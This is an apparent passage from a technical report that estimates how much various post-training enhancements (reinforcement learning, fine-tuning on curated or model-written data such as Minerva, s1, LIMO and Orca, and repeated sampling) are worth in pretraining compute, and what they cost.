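Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, accept that some reinforcement learning only sharpens what the base model already does. They point out that models trained this way often do worse on hard competitions such as AIME and HMMT, which require a model to explore several approaches. Training with meaningless or self-generated rewards hasn't given promising results on these competitions, and rewards for correct answers have worked substantially better. They argue that training goes beyond sharpening when the model learns, for example, to chain basic skills it already has into a longer solution.

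The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. Suppose a model can add and multiply but almost never combines forty such steps without an error. A version that does so reliably has learned something useful, even though the original could already do each step. Krishnamurthy and colleagues would classify this as strategy improvement, while Setlur and Kumar would call it discovery.

### What each view predicts for the gain

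If reinforcement learning mainly selects among answers the base model can already produce, the base model's coverage limits what training can add. The compute-equivalent gain should be close to 1 on problems the base model never solves, and more training should eventually stop helping. The gain should also overlap heavily with the gain from best-of-n, because a base model with many attempts and a good verifier would already have much of the benefit. Multiplying the two gains would count that shared benefit twice. In this case, a safety evaluator could estimate the result of training in advance by sampling the base model thousands of times.

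If reinforcement learning builds new ability, the trained model should keep its lead however many attempts the base model gets. The gain should also continue to grow as companies spend more on it, and sampling the base model would underestimate the danger.

Even training that only helps a model choose among answers it can already produce can yield a very large gain. On MATH, Llama 3 produced at least one correct answer to nearly every problem when sampled many times, but without an answer key it submitted a wrong answer more than half the time. A training method that closed part of that gap would greatly help anyone who can't check the answers.

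Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues show this in theory, using the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The training data contains many short answers and a few long ones that work through the string. A model trained only to predict the next token needs extreme amounts of data or compute to master the task. Reinforcement learning makes the long solutions more common because they succeed more often, and the model then learns from them. The compute-equivalent gain could therefore be enormous, even though every method was already in the data.

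A large compute-equivalent gain, such as Epoch AI's estimate of 10, doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or selects ones the base model already has. A better test is whether the trained model keeps its advantage when the base model gets many attempts. The evidence for selection is stronger at present, but it comes mostly from small experiments, which may be weak evidence about the long training runs that produced current reasoning models. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites OpenAI's report that o3 used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1, and attributes most of the improvement between them to reinforcement learning. The two models have almost equal pretraining losses but differ by 6.5 points on the index, so additional reinforcement learning was still improving performance at that scale.

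Both views allow the gain to depend on the base model. In the invented arithmetic, two copies started at the same score, but the same training left one at about 50% and brought the other above 95%. A gain measured on GPT-4o therefore may not hold for a model with better pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that earlier studies had not examined how the amount of pretraining changes the returns to reinforcement learning. It studies this question in chess, where a program can check every move.

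OpenAI's history suggests that better pretraining lets reinforcement learning achieve more. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the company's groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose pretraining loss was about 0.76, far below o3's 0.902. OpenAI also improved its reinforcement learning between the two models, so the comparison can't show how much each improvement contributed.

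## Fine-tuning on specialised, curated and model-written data

Developers can choose a model's training material in advance, whereas in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own latest attempts. The material may be a large body of specialized text, a few hundred carefully picked examples, or model-written answers. The survey's compute-equivalent gains for such data range from about 5 to 1,700, and reach 1,200,000 with majority voting.

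### Minerva and technical text

Standard cleaning of web pages for pretraining removes much of their mathematics, because it strips out symbols and formatting that formulas need. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues at Google kept the notation intact. They collected 17.5 billion tokens of web pages containing formulas and 21 billion tokens of scientific papers, about 118 GB in total. They then continued training PaLM to predict the next token on this material, with 5% ordinary text mixed in, and called the resulting models Minerva.

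The table gives the percentage of problems solved. OCWCourses consists of 272 undergraduate science problems from MIT courses, and MMLU-STEM is the science and mathematics part of MMLU.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM | MATH | OCWCourses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 4.1 | 22.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| PaLM 62B | 33.0 | 39.1 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| PaLM 540B | 56.5 | 58.7 | 8.8 | 7.1 |
| Minerva 8B | 16.2 | 35.6 | 14.1 | 7.7 |
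| Minerva 62B | 52.4 | 53.9 | 27.6 | 12.9 |
| Minerva 540B | 58.8 | 63.9 | 33.6 | 17.6 |
| Minerva 8B, voting | 28.4 | 43.4 | 25.4 | 12.5 |
| Minerva 62B, voting | 68.5 | 63.5 | 43.4 | 23.5 |

The smallest Minerva beats the largest plain PaLM on MATH and OCWCourses, so Davidson and colleagues put the compute-equivalent gain above 67. The MATH result is clear, but the margin on OCWCourses is only 0.6 points, or about two problems. The smallest Minerva's extra training used 164 billion tokens, which is about four passes through the technical text and a fifth as many tokens as PaLM's pretraining. Counting this training lowers the ratio of training compute between the two models from 67 to about 55.

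On the other two benchmarks, GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, the general model PaLM 540B beats the smallest Minerva by 40 and 23 points respectively. It also beats the 62-billion-parameter Minerva by 4 or 5 points. GSM8K requires only school arithmetic and careful reading, which PaLM had already learned from ordinary text as it was scaled up.

Davidson and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the plain PaLM scores, which gave these compute-equivalent gains:

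| Benchmark | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain with majority voting added |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 5 | 12 |

They consider some of these values implausibly high and suspect that the scores don't grow in a straight line. Plain PaLM gained only about 4 points on MATH with each tenfold increase in compute, so reaching Minerva's scores means extrapolating a very long way. The value of 1,700 implies that a plain model would need about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to solve 14.1% of the MATH problems, which is more than outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute. Yet when Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, a general OpenAI model released before GPT-4, it solved 19.1%. That model comes from another family and had its own post-training, but its score gives reason to doubt the 1,700 figure.

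The GSM8K row has a different problem, as its two published gains seem to come from different model sizes. At 62 billion parameters, a line through PaLM's scores gives a gain of about 5 from fine-tuning and nearly 20 with voting, rather than the published 6. At 8 billion, it gives about 2.5 from fine-tuning and between 6 and 7 with voting. Elsewhere in the survey, the combined gain on the two easier benchmarks is 30, which matches neither 6 nor 12.

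Fine-tuning raised the largest model's GSM8K score by only 2.3 points, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.2. This may be partly because this model had the least extra training, at 26 billion tokens.

The survey classifies Minerva under "data cleaning", but PaLM's pretraining data did not include these web pages or papers. The gain therefore comes from new mathematical text as well as from better notation. Separating the two effects would require a model trained on the same pages with the symbols stripped out, which Lewkowycz and colleagues don't report.

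The Minerva paper checked whether Minerva had memorized the tests. It searched the web pages in the training data for 100 MATH problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved with high confidence, and found none of them. Changing the wording or the numbers in 20 problems did not systematically lower the model's accuracy. In a sample of solutions with correct final answers, about 8% had flawed reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest level, so the MATH scores somewhat overstate how often Minerva could solve the problems.

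The gains from different enhancements can overlap. Further fine-tuning on MATH's own training problems clearly improved plain PaLM but did not improve Minerva, because training on specialized text had already given Minerva whatever it could have learned from those problems.

### A thousand examples

A fine-tuning set can also be tiny. LIMA, a 2023 study, found that 1,000 examples can be enough to teach a pretrained model to respond the way users prefer. Two studies from early 2025 fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on sets of that size for mathematical reasoning.

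In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write a chain of thought and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that a Qwen model with 7 or 32 billion parameters could solve. From the remaining 24,496 they drew 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long chains of thought. Only 53.6% of the chosen solutions were correct, but they kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn how to reason, not the answers. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

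They also used budget forcing. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the program blocks the ending and adds the word "Wait", which often makes the model recheck its work. Repeating this raised the score up to about six times, after which it stopped helping.

For *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) narrowed tens of millions of problems to 817. They discarded problems that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only those that much stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, often failed to solve. People and models wrote the solutions, and the researchers selected those with clear steps and frequent checks.

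| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH (500 problems) | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, tested for *s1* | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, tested for *LIMO* | none | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| R1 distilled into a 32B model | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
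| OpenAI's o1-preview | not published | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

Neither study converts these results into compute. Denain's rough slope for GPQA Diamond implies a compute-equivalent gain of about 4 for s1's fine-tuning, or about 8 with budget forcing, and about 36 for LIMO's if LIMO was tested on the same questions. These estimates are very loose. Muennighoff and colleagues' margins of error on GPQA are around 8 points in either direction, enough to multiply or divide an estimate by nearly 5. Both models also write much longer answers than the original Qwen, so part of the gain comes from extra inference, as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

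The gain on AIME is larger but even harder to interpret. The 2024 competition has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The same untuned Qwen model scored 26.7 in one study and 16.5 in the other, which sampled answers differently. This 10.2-point gap is a quarter of LIMO's improvement.

Both tuned models scored higher than o1-preview on the mathematics tests but lower on GPQA, by 14 points for s1 and nearly 7 for LIMO. GPQA covers biology, chemistry and physics, where answering a question often requires a fact the model must already know, and a small set of worked solutions can't supply many facts.

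The benefit of selecting examples is less clear than the titles suggest. Training Qwen on a random 1,000 of the Gemini solutions gave most of s1's improvement on MATH, reaching 90.6 compared with s1's 93.0. The selected examples did better on AIME (50.0 against 36.7), a difference of four problems. Training on all 59,000 examples produced about the same scores as training on the selected 1,000, but took 394 chip-hours instead of 7.

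Ye and colleagues' comparison with larger datasets supports the same conclusion. Fine-tuning the same Qwen model on 100,000 problems with ordinary short solutions lowered its average over ten benchmarks from 49.9 to 32.3. Fine-tuning it on 114,000 examples written by DeepSeek R1 raised the average to 58.3, and LIMO's 817 examples raised it to 72.8. In a separate test with 500 problems per set, replacing easy problems with past AIME questions raised the AIME 2024 score by 16 points.

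### The base model's share

Muennighoff and colleagues think that the model could already reason because its pretraining text contained so much reasoning, and that fine-tuning only activates this ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the s1 result. If that is right, the same examples should help a model with weaker pretraining much less.

Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned the older Qwen1.5-32B on the same 817 examples used for LIMO. It has the same design and size as its successor but less mathematics and code in its pretraining. After fine-tuning, it scored 10.0 on AIME, below the newer model's score before any fine-tuning, and 60.4 on MATH, against 94.8 for LIMO.

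*MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports a similar pattern among models with fewer than a billion parameters. When several models received the same fine-tuning on reasoning data, those with better pretraining were better at reasoning afterwards. Fine-tuning on reasoning data also worked considerably better after general instruction tuning.

Reinforcement learning on tiny datasets depends on pretraining too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained models on as few as eight problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has extra mathematical pretraining, kept improving for more than 300 steps, and its gains carried over to other tests. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the same architecture without the extra pretraining, stopped improving sooner, and its gains carried over less. Llama models mastered the eight problems within about 100 steps but needed more data to do well on new ones. *LIMR*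 (2025) found that selecting data also helps in reinforcement learning, with 1,389 chosen problems working at least as well as the full set of 8,523.

A model tuned on few examples may also be less robust than its scores suggest. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested how well models recover from misleading steps in their reasoning. LIMO did worst, although it reasoned well on its own. Experiments with a smaller Qwen model suggest that small datasets make recovery unpredictable rather than always worse, since versions saved at different points in the same training run varied enormously.

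A compute-equivalent gain measured on Qwen2.5 is therefore weak evidence of the gain on Llama or Qwen1.5, even at the same size and with the same 817 examples.

### Effective data transferred

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), by Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, measures how much pretraining contributes to a small fine-tuning set. It compares models trained from scratch to predict Python code with models first pretrained on ordinary text. The "effective data transferred" is how much more Python a model of the same size would need, starting from scratch, to reach the pretrained model's loss.

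In one example, a 40-million-parameter model pretrained on English was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. A model trained from scratch would have needed about 1,000 times as much Python, or roughly 300 million characters, to do as well.

For small fine-tuning sets, the results followed a simple formula:

D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the size of the fine-tuning set (both in characters), and N is the number of parameters. For the move from text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. Dividing both sides by D_F shows how many times over pretraining multiplies the fine-tuning set:

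D_T / D_F = k × N^β / (D_F)^(1 − α)

For the 40-million-parameter example, this comes to a little under 500, about half the measured value. Making the model ten times as large would raise the multiplier by a factor of 2.4, while using ten times as much fine-tuning data would cut it by a factor of 6.6. Pretraining therefore helps most when the model is large and the fine-tuning set is small, as in s1 and LIMO.

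The multiplier also depends on the content of the pretraining data. When half of the pretraining text was code in other programming languages, the same formula, with new values of k and α, gives the 40-million-parameter model a multiplier nearly four times as high. Qwen2.5 had the same kind of advantage over Qwen1.5.

The measure is roughly the reverse of a compute-equivalent gain, because it expresses the value of pretraining as an amount of fine-tuning data. The two can't be converted into each other, because Hernandez and colleagues measured loss on Python rather than test scores, and held model size fixed. They also caution that other pairs of datasets might not follow the formula.

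Pretraining can hurt performance. When Hernandez and colleagues trained very small models on plenty of Python, those that started from scratch ended up better than the pretrained ones. They call this ossification, meaning that pretraining has left the weights in a state from which the model has trouble recovering.

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, extended the idea to five datasets, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters saved at 15 points in its pretraining. Barnett fitted the loss after fine-tuning with

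L = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

where p is the amount of pretraining and f the amount of fine-tuning data. A, α and β are fitted constants (different from the ones above), and E is the loss that no amount of data can remove. With unlimited pretraining, the first term vanishes and only G is left in the brackets. Barnett calls G the transfer gap. If it is small, more general pretraining can do most of the work. If it is large, someone has to collect more data for the task itself.

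The gap, G, was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers, 1.3 for a statistics textbook and 2.6 for biographies from an invented world, whose facts no other text could contain. It was surprisingly small, at 0.55, for the genome of a house cat. Barnett's explanation is that a model can learn little from the sequence, so fine-tuning adds little.

A specialized model should keep its advantage over a larger general one where the transfer gap is large, as it might be for a company's internal records. More pretraining can let the general model catch up if the gap is small. Barnett tested only one model size and measured only loss, so this is a prediction and not yet a finding about competing products.

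### Orca and the imitation objection

A developer can have a stronger model write the training data. Orca is a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 6 million answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were prompted to explain their reasoning in detail. Davidson and colleagues found that Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests and estimated a compute-equivalent gain of about 10. The fine-tuning took about 2.5% as much compute as pretraining.

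The estimate of 10 depends more on a guess about ChatGPT's training compute than on a measurement of Orca. Davidson and colleagues assumed that GPT-3.5's compute lay between GPT-3's and a tenth of GPT-4's, or 4 to 24 times Orca's, and took the geometric midpoint. Orca and ChatGPT also come from different model families. ChatGPT had already been through instruction tuning and RLHF, so the comparison is between two enhanced models, although the definition requires an unenhanced one as the baseline.

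Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, argued that this kind of training copies a model's style more than its ability. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, mostly shared online by users.

Crowd workers judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on MMLU, Natural Questions and HumanEval, which test knowledge, factual recall and programming, the imitation models did no better than the LLaMA models they came from, and sometimes worse. Using a larger base model helped, but adding more imitation data didn't. In one example, the imitation model answered a technical question with the same confident structure as ChatGPT, but its explanation was completely wrong.

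By the survey's measure, broad imitation has a large compute-equivalent gain in human preference but a gain of 1 or less on these benchmarks. InstructGPT shows a similar pattern.

Imitating a model on one task worked much better, and it takes far less data than copying everything the model can do. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions. Fine-tuning LLaMA on these pairs greatly improved its accuracy on that benchmark, bringing it close to ChatGPT's.

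The objection doesn't refute Orca's result, because Orca was trained on very different data from the models in the imitation study. If each of Orca's examples had about 1,000 tokens, as Davidson and colleagues assume, its training set was around 40 times as large as the biggest one in that study. The answers in Orca's training set also contained worked reasoning, which shared conversations often lack. Gudibande and colleagues themselves said that matching ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous and much more varied dataset. Davidson and colleagues mention the objection but find Orca "remarkably general".

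### Distilling chains of thought

Since 2025, developers have mostly used stronger models to write long chains of thought for fine-tuning, as in s1. With budget forcing, s1 came within about 3 points of its teacher, Gemini, on AIME. This result is hard to explain as imitation of style, because AIME problems have exact numerical answers.

The teacher and the amount of data both seem to matter. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 with 800,000 examples scored 72.6 on AIME, well above s1 and about 7 points below R1. Bespoke-32B, distilled from reasoning models with 17,000 examples, scored 63.3. Muennighoff and colleagues later made s1.1 by replacing Gemini's chains of thought in s1's training set with R1's, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes. The share of correct solutions in the training set rose from 53.6% to 63.0%, and they consider the resulting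 model better. They also consider it an open question whether 1,000 examples could ever match 800,000.

In ordinary distillation the student learns from finished solutions, but at test time it has to continue from its own steps, including its mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the solutions and the teacher give feedback on them, so the training data change as the student improves.

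### The teacher's compute

The compute-equivalent gain for a distilled model counts only the student's training. Training Orca took about 8 × 10²² FLOP, including fine-tuning. Training GPT-4, one of its teachers, took about 240 times as much by outside estimates. Orca's one-time compute overhead of 2.5% excludes both GPT-4's training compute and the inference compute that the teachers used to write 6 million answers.

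In an older example from Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of BERT's training compute, a 30- to 40-fold saving. But someone had to train BERT first, so producing both models took 103% of BERT's compute.

Fine-tuning on the small curated sets takes little compute, but this again leaves out the substantial compute used to select the examples. To end up with 1,000 examples, Muennighoff and colleagues had Gemini answer 59,029 questions, ran two Qwen models on most of them and used Claude to grade the results. To find their 817 examples, Ye and colleagues filtered tens of millions of problems with one model and then ran several stronger models repeatedly on those that remained.

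Whether to count the teacher's training compute depends on the question. Someone who wants a good small model and can already use a large one doesn't need to count it. A safety evaluator should also leave it out when asking what an outsider with little compute could build. But a forecaster who wants to know how much compute the industry needs to reach a new level of ability has to include it. As Davidson and colleagues point out, learning from a larger teacher can't improve the largest models, because no larger model exists to teach them.

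### Data that a model writes for itself

A model can train without a teacher model if something else can check its output. Haluptzok and colleagues (2022), whose results Davidson and colleagues analyzed, had language models write programming puzzles along with solutions. A Python interpreter ran each solution, and the models trained on the ones that worked. They then wrote more puzzles and repeated the process.

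After fine-tuning on a million puzzles, the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, beat an untuned model with 2.7 billion. Both were pretrained on the same text, so the compute-equivalent gain is above 22. Fine-tuning took about 0.04% as much compute as pretraining, not counting the compute used to generate the puzzles and the failed solutions.

The baseline was weak because the larger model had no fine-tuning for programming. Each model also had 100 attempts at every problem. Davidson and colleagues note that the gain would be significantly bigger with 10 attempts, so the figure depends on the number of attempts, which has little to do with the training data.

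In a separate experiment, a small model learned from solutions written by a larger one. Its score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% when the training data included unchecked solutions, and to 38.2% when the interpreter had removed the wrong ones. Without an interpreter, a model can train on the answers it gives most often. Davidson and colleagues cite 2022 research in which this improved question answering.

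Current models have less to gain from their own solutions. In *Beyond Correctness*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning mode turned off. They looked for problems that the model got wrong at first but solved within four more attempts. In some of those attempts, they asked it to check its earlier answer. They then fine-tuned the model on 616 of its own correct solutions to these problems.

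On 106 new problems of this kind, accuracy rose from 0% to 47.2%. The starting score was zero only because the researchers had picked problems the model had failed, so almost any change to the model could raise the score. In an earlier test on similar problems, even training on wrong solutions brought accuracy to 29.2%.

The result on a broader, mixed set of 735 problems is a better guide. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 51.8%, a net gain of about nine problems. The tuned model solved about 60 problems that the original had failed, but failed about 51 that the original had solved. Training on a random selection of correct solutions lowered overall accuracy to 49.1%.

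## What the enhancements cost compared with pretraining

Fine-tuning a model on a few hundred of its own solutions takes almost no compute. For most of the enhancements in the 2023 survey, Davidson and colleagues estimate that the one-time compute is less than 1% of what pretraining used. The table lists their estimates and an important expense that neither figure includes.

| Enhancement | One-time cost (% of pretraining) | Inference cost (multiple) | Also needed |
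|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 0 | 5 to 50 | Solved examples |
| Chain of thought | 0 | up to 10 | Examples with working |
| LATS on HumanEval | 0 | about 80 | Engineers' time |
| Tree of Thoughts | 0 | about 100 | A scaffold for each task |
| Process supervision | 0.001 | 1 | 800,000 human labels |
| WebGPT | 0.01 | 1 | About 1,550 hours of demonstrations |
| Self-written puzzles | 0.04 | 1 | Generating the puzzles and failed solutions |
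| Verifier, best of 100 | 0.05 | 200 | Generating 750,000 solutions |
| Toolformer | 0.1 | 1 | Proposing and checking tool calls |
| InstructGPT | 0.31 | 1 | Contractors' answers and rankings |
| AlphaCode's six enhancements | 0.45 | under 2 | Past competition problems |
| Orca | 2.5 | 1 | Two larger teacher models |
| RETRO | under 3.3 | under 1.1 | A database of text |
| Minerva | 10 | 1 | Collecting technical text |
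| Minerva with voting | 10 | over 16 or over 64 | The same |

The inference multiples have different baselines. Process supervision has a multiple of 1 because the system it improves already generates and checks many solutions per problem. AlphaCode's multiple is likewise relative to a system that already writes thousands of programs. Both multiples would be far higher relative to a system that generates a single answer.

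### From token counts to a percentage

Most of these percentages come from counting tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so if the model that reads the fine-tuning data is as large as the pretrained one, the parameters cancel:

one-time cost = fine-tuning tokens / pretraining tokens

The GSM8K verifier was trained for one pass over 100 solutions to each of 7,500 problems. Davidson and colleagues assume about 200 tokens per solution, which makes 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the 300 billion used to pretrain GPT-3. The same training set would be only 0.001% of the pretraining data for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens.

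This figure leaves out the compute used to generate the solutions. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third as many as training on it, so including generation raises the total to about 0.07% of pretraining compute. The increase is small because the verifier was trained on every solution. If a filter had kept only one solution in 100, each token of training data would have taken about 200 operations per parameter to generate and about six to train on.

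The survey's method clearly underestimates the compute used to fine-tune InstructGPT. It gives 0.31% of pretraining compute, with 0.14% for supervised fine-tuning and 0.17% for reinforcement learning, but Ouyang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning alone took about 1.6%. The survey counted only the compute for training on the tokens in the answers. The reinforcement learning run also had to generate and score those answers, and the final version mixed in extra pretraining updates.

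The 10% figure for Minerva is based on chip time, not tokens, and applies to the largest model. Counting tokens gives about 3% for that model and about 21% for the smallest, whose published gain is above 67. These errors don't overturn the survey's conclusion, since even 21% extra compute is small when the same result would otherwise take 67 times the compute. But they show that estimates of one-time compute can be off by a factor of five.

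### Labor and failed experiments

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they estimate only compute. For process supervision, they add that labeling 800,000 steps at five seconds each would take thousands of hours. At that rate it would take only about 1,100 hours, though five seconds seems very fast for checking a step of competition mathematics.

Even at that speed, the labels cost far more than the compute. The survey cites an estimate of $50 million for GPT-4's training compute, and 0.001% of that is $500. If labelers earned $20 an hour, 1,100 hours would cost $22,000, or 44 times as much.

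Training data for reinforcement learning can be much more expensive. It consists largely of environments, which give the model tasks, somewhere to carry them out and a way of checking the result. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, estimates that a single high-quality software engineering task now sells for more than $10,000 and that the laboratories' data budgets will exceed $10 billion this year, according to 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*. Environments also have to be checked, which adds to the cost. Anthropic has several thousand of them and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

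Failed experiments are harder to assign to any one enhancement. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that about 10% of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest included experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The survey's percentages leave out exploratory compute for both enhancements and pretraining, so they would still be right if both needed it in equal proportion. Nobody has published the figures needed to check that.

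Whether these costs matter depends on who bears them. A company that invents an enhancement pays for the failed attempts too, while a competitor who learns what worked can replicate the result for a fraction of the cost, as Epoch AI points out. Competitors can also reuse published labels, but these don't always suit another model. For example, labels collected for process supervision worked poorly for Snell and colleagues' PaLM 2 models. For a safety evaluator worried about what outsiders could do with a model, the cost of replication is the relevant one. The survey's low figures, which also leave out the training of teacher models, are closer to that cost.

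### When repeated sampling costs less than a larger model

A developer who wants better answers can train a larger model or sample a smaller one many times. Training the larger model takes extra compute once, while repeated sampling takes extra compute for every question, so which option uses less depends on how many questions the model will answer.

Suppose that a large model with N_L parameters answers each question once, and that a small model with N_S parameters does equally well if it generates k answers. They read D_L and D_S tokens in pretraining. Each answer has T tokens, and users ask Q questions in total. With six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each generated token, the totals are

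small model: 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_S × k × T × Q

large model: 6 × N_L × D_L + 2 × N_L × T × Q

Setting them equal and solving for Q gives the break-even point:

Q* = 3 × (N_L × D_L − N_S × D_S) / ( T × (k × N_S − N_L) )

When k × N_S is larger than N_L, the small model takes less compute overall only if it answers fewer than Q* questions. Otherwise, it takes less compute however many questions it answers.

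With the GSM8K verifier, for example, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored slightly higher than the 175-billion-parameter version did with a single answer. Both models were pretrained on 300 billion tokens. Here k is about 200 (the multiple in the table of costs), and T is also about 200.

| | 6B with verifier | 175B, one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (FLOP) | 1.1 × 10²² | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Each question (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ | 7 × 10¹³ |

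The small system uses about 3 × 10²³ fewer operations in training but an extra 4.1 × 10¹⁴ on each question, so it uses less compute overall for up to about 740 million questions. A service that received ten million questions a day would pass that number in two and a half months, while someone with 1,000 problems to solve would stay far below it.

If both models are trained on the same amount of text, solving the equation for k instead of Q gives the formula Snell and colleagues used to match compute budgets.

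The same calculation works for reasoning models, with k as the ratio of answer lengths. Take Epoch AI's central gain of 10, and suppose that the reasoning model writes 30 times as many tokens as a plain one, the most that Ord found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on MATH Level 5. A plain model trained with ten times the compute would have about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much training text. Ignoring the cost of the reasoning training, the break-even point comes when

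Q × T = 27 × D_S / (30 − 3.2) ≈ D_S

The larger plain model uses less total compute once its answers add up to about as many tokens as the reasoning model read in pretraining. If the reasoning model read 10 trillion tokens and a plain answer takes 500, that happens at 20 billion questions. A popular product could reach that number, which is why Ord stresses the compute that recurs with each answer.

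*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) examined this exchange across repeated sampling, tree search and other techniques. It found that developers could often cut training compute about tenfold by using ten times as much inference compute, or somewhat more, and could cut it much further when answers were easy to check. The GSM8K system did better, using 29 times less training compute for seven times more inference compute. This is probably partly because OpenAI trained its largest GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter, so a large model with a better balance of parameters and training data could have reached the same score with less compute.

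The formula gives an operation the same cost in training and in use. But chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text one token at a time, so the break-even point in money tends to come earlier.

### The growth of reinforcement learning

Even when it first appeared, reinforcement learning for reasoning took more compute than nearly every enhancement in the survey. Epoch AI estimated that it added less than 20% to the training compute of early reasoning models, and o3 then used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1. SemiAnalysis states that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If o1's reinforcement learning used 5% as much compute as pretraining GPT-4o, o3's would have used 50%.

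Scaling up reinforcement learning adds little to total training compute at first. Multiplying its compute by ten raises the total by about 9% if it starts at 1% of pretraining compute, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if the two start equal. The small early increases help explain why OpenAI concentrated on post-training for GPT-5. Epoch AI argues that additional compute brought better returns in post-training, but in September 2025 it expected training compute to rise again, with GPT-6 using more than GPT-4.5.

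Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, has since disclosed that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model used more compute than pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026).

The only figures for the largest companies are outside estimates. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) presents SemiAnalysis's estimates for the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI. From the first quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2026, pretraining falls from 67% of the total to 7%, while post-training, including reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%. Post-training therefore goes from using about one-thirteenth as much compute as pretraining to about eight times as much.

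These are shares of all the compute the two companies use, not of the compute that trained any one model, and the later quarters are projections. The 55% presumably includes many experiments. We therefore can't conclude that the reinforcement learning behind a current Claude or GPT model took eight times as much compute as its pretraining.

The companies' own disclosures don't show what the enhancements cost compared with pretraining. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to its stock market filing. Most of it went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how laboratories allocate their compute. The company's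 figures for one week in July put safety work at about 6% of research compute and research led by AI at about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither category separates pretraining from reinforcement learning.

Kaplan has since disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. An Anthropic employee clarified that this includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*. At the survey's price for GPT-4, $50 million for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, such a model would cost at most $250 million, and compute has probably become cheaper since. Even several models at that price would account for only a small part of Anthropic's bill, which suggests that exploration still makes up most of it, as it did at OpenAI in 2024.

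### What more reinforcement learning buys

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured the returns in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They tracked how often models solved problems withheld from training as the run went on, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / ( 1 + (C_mid / C)^B )

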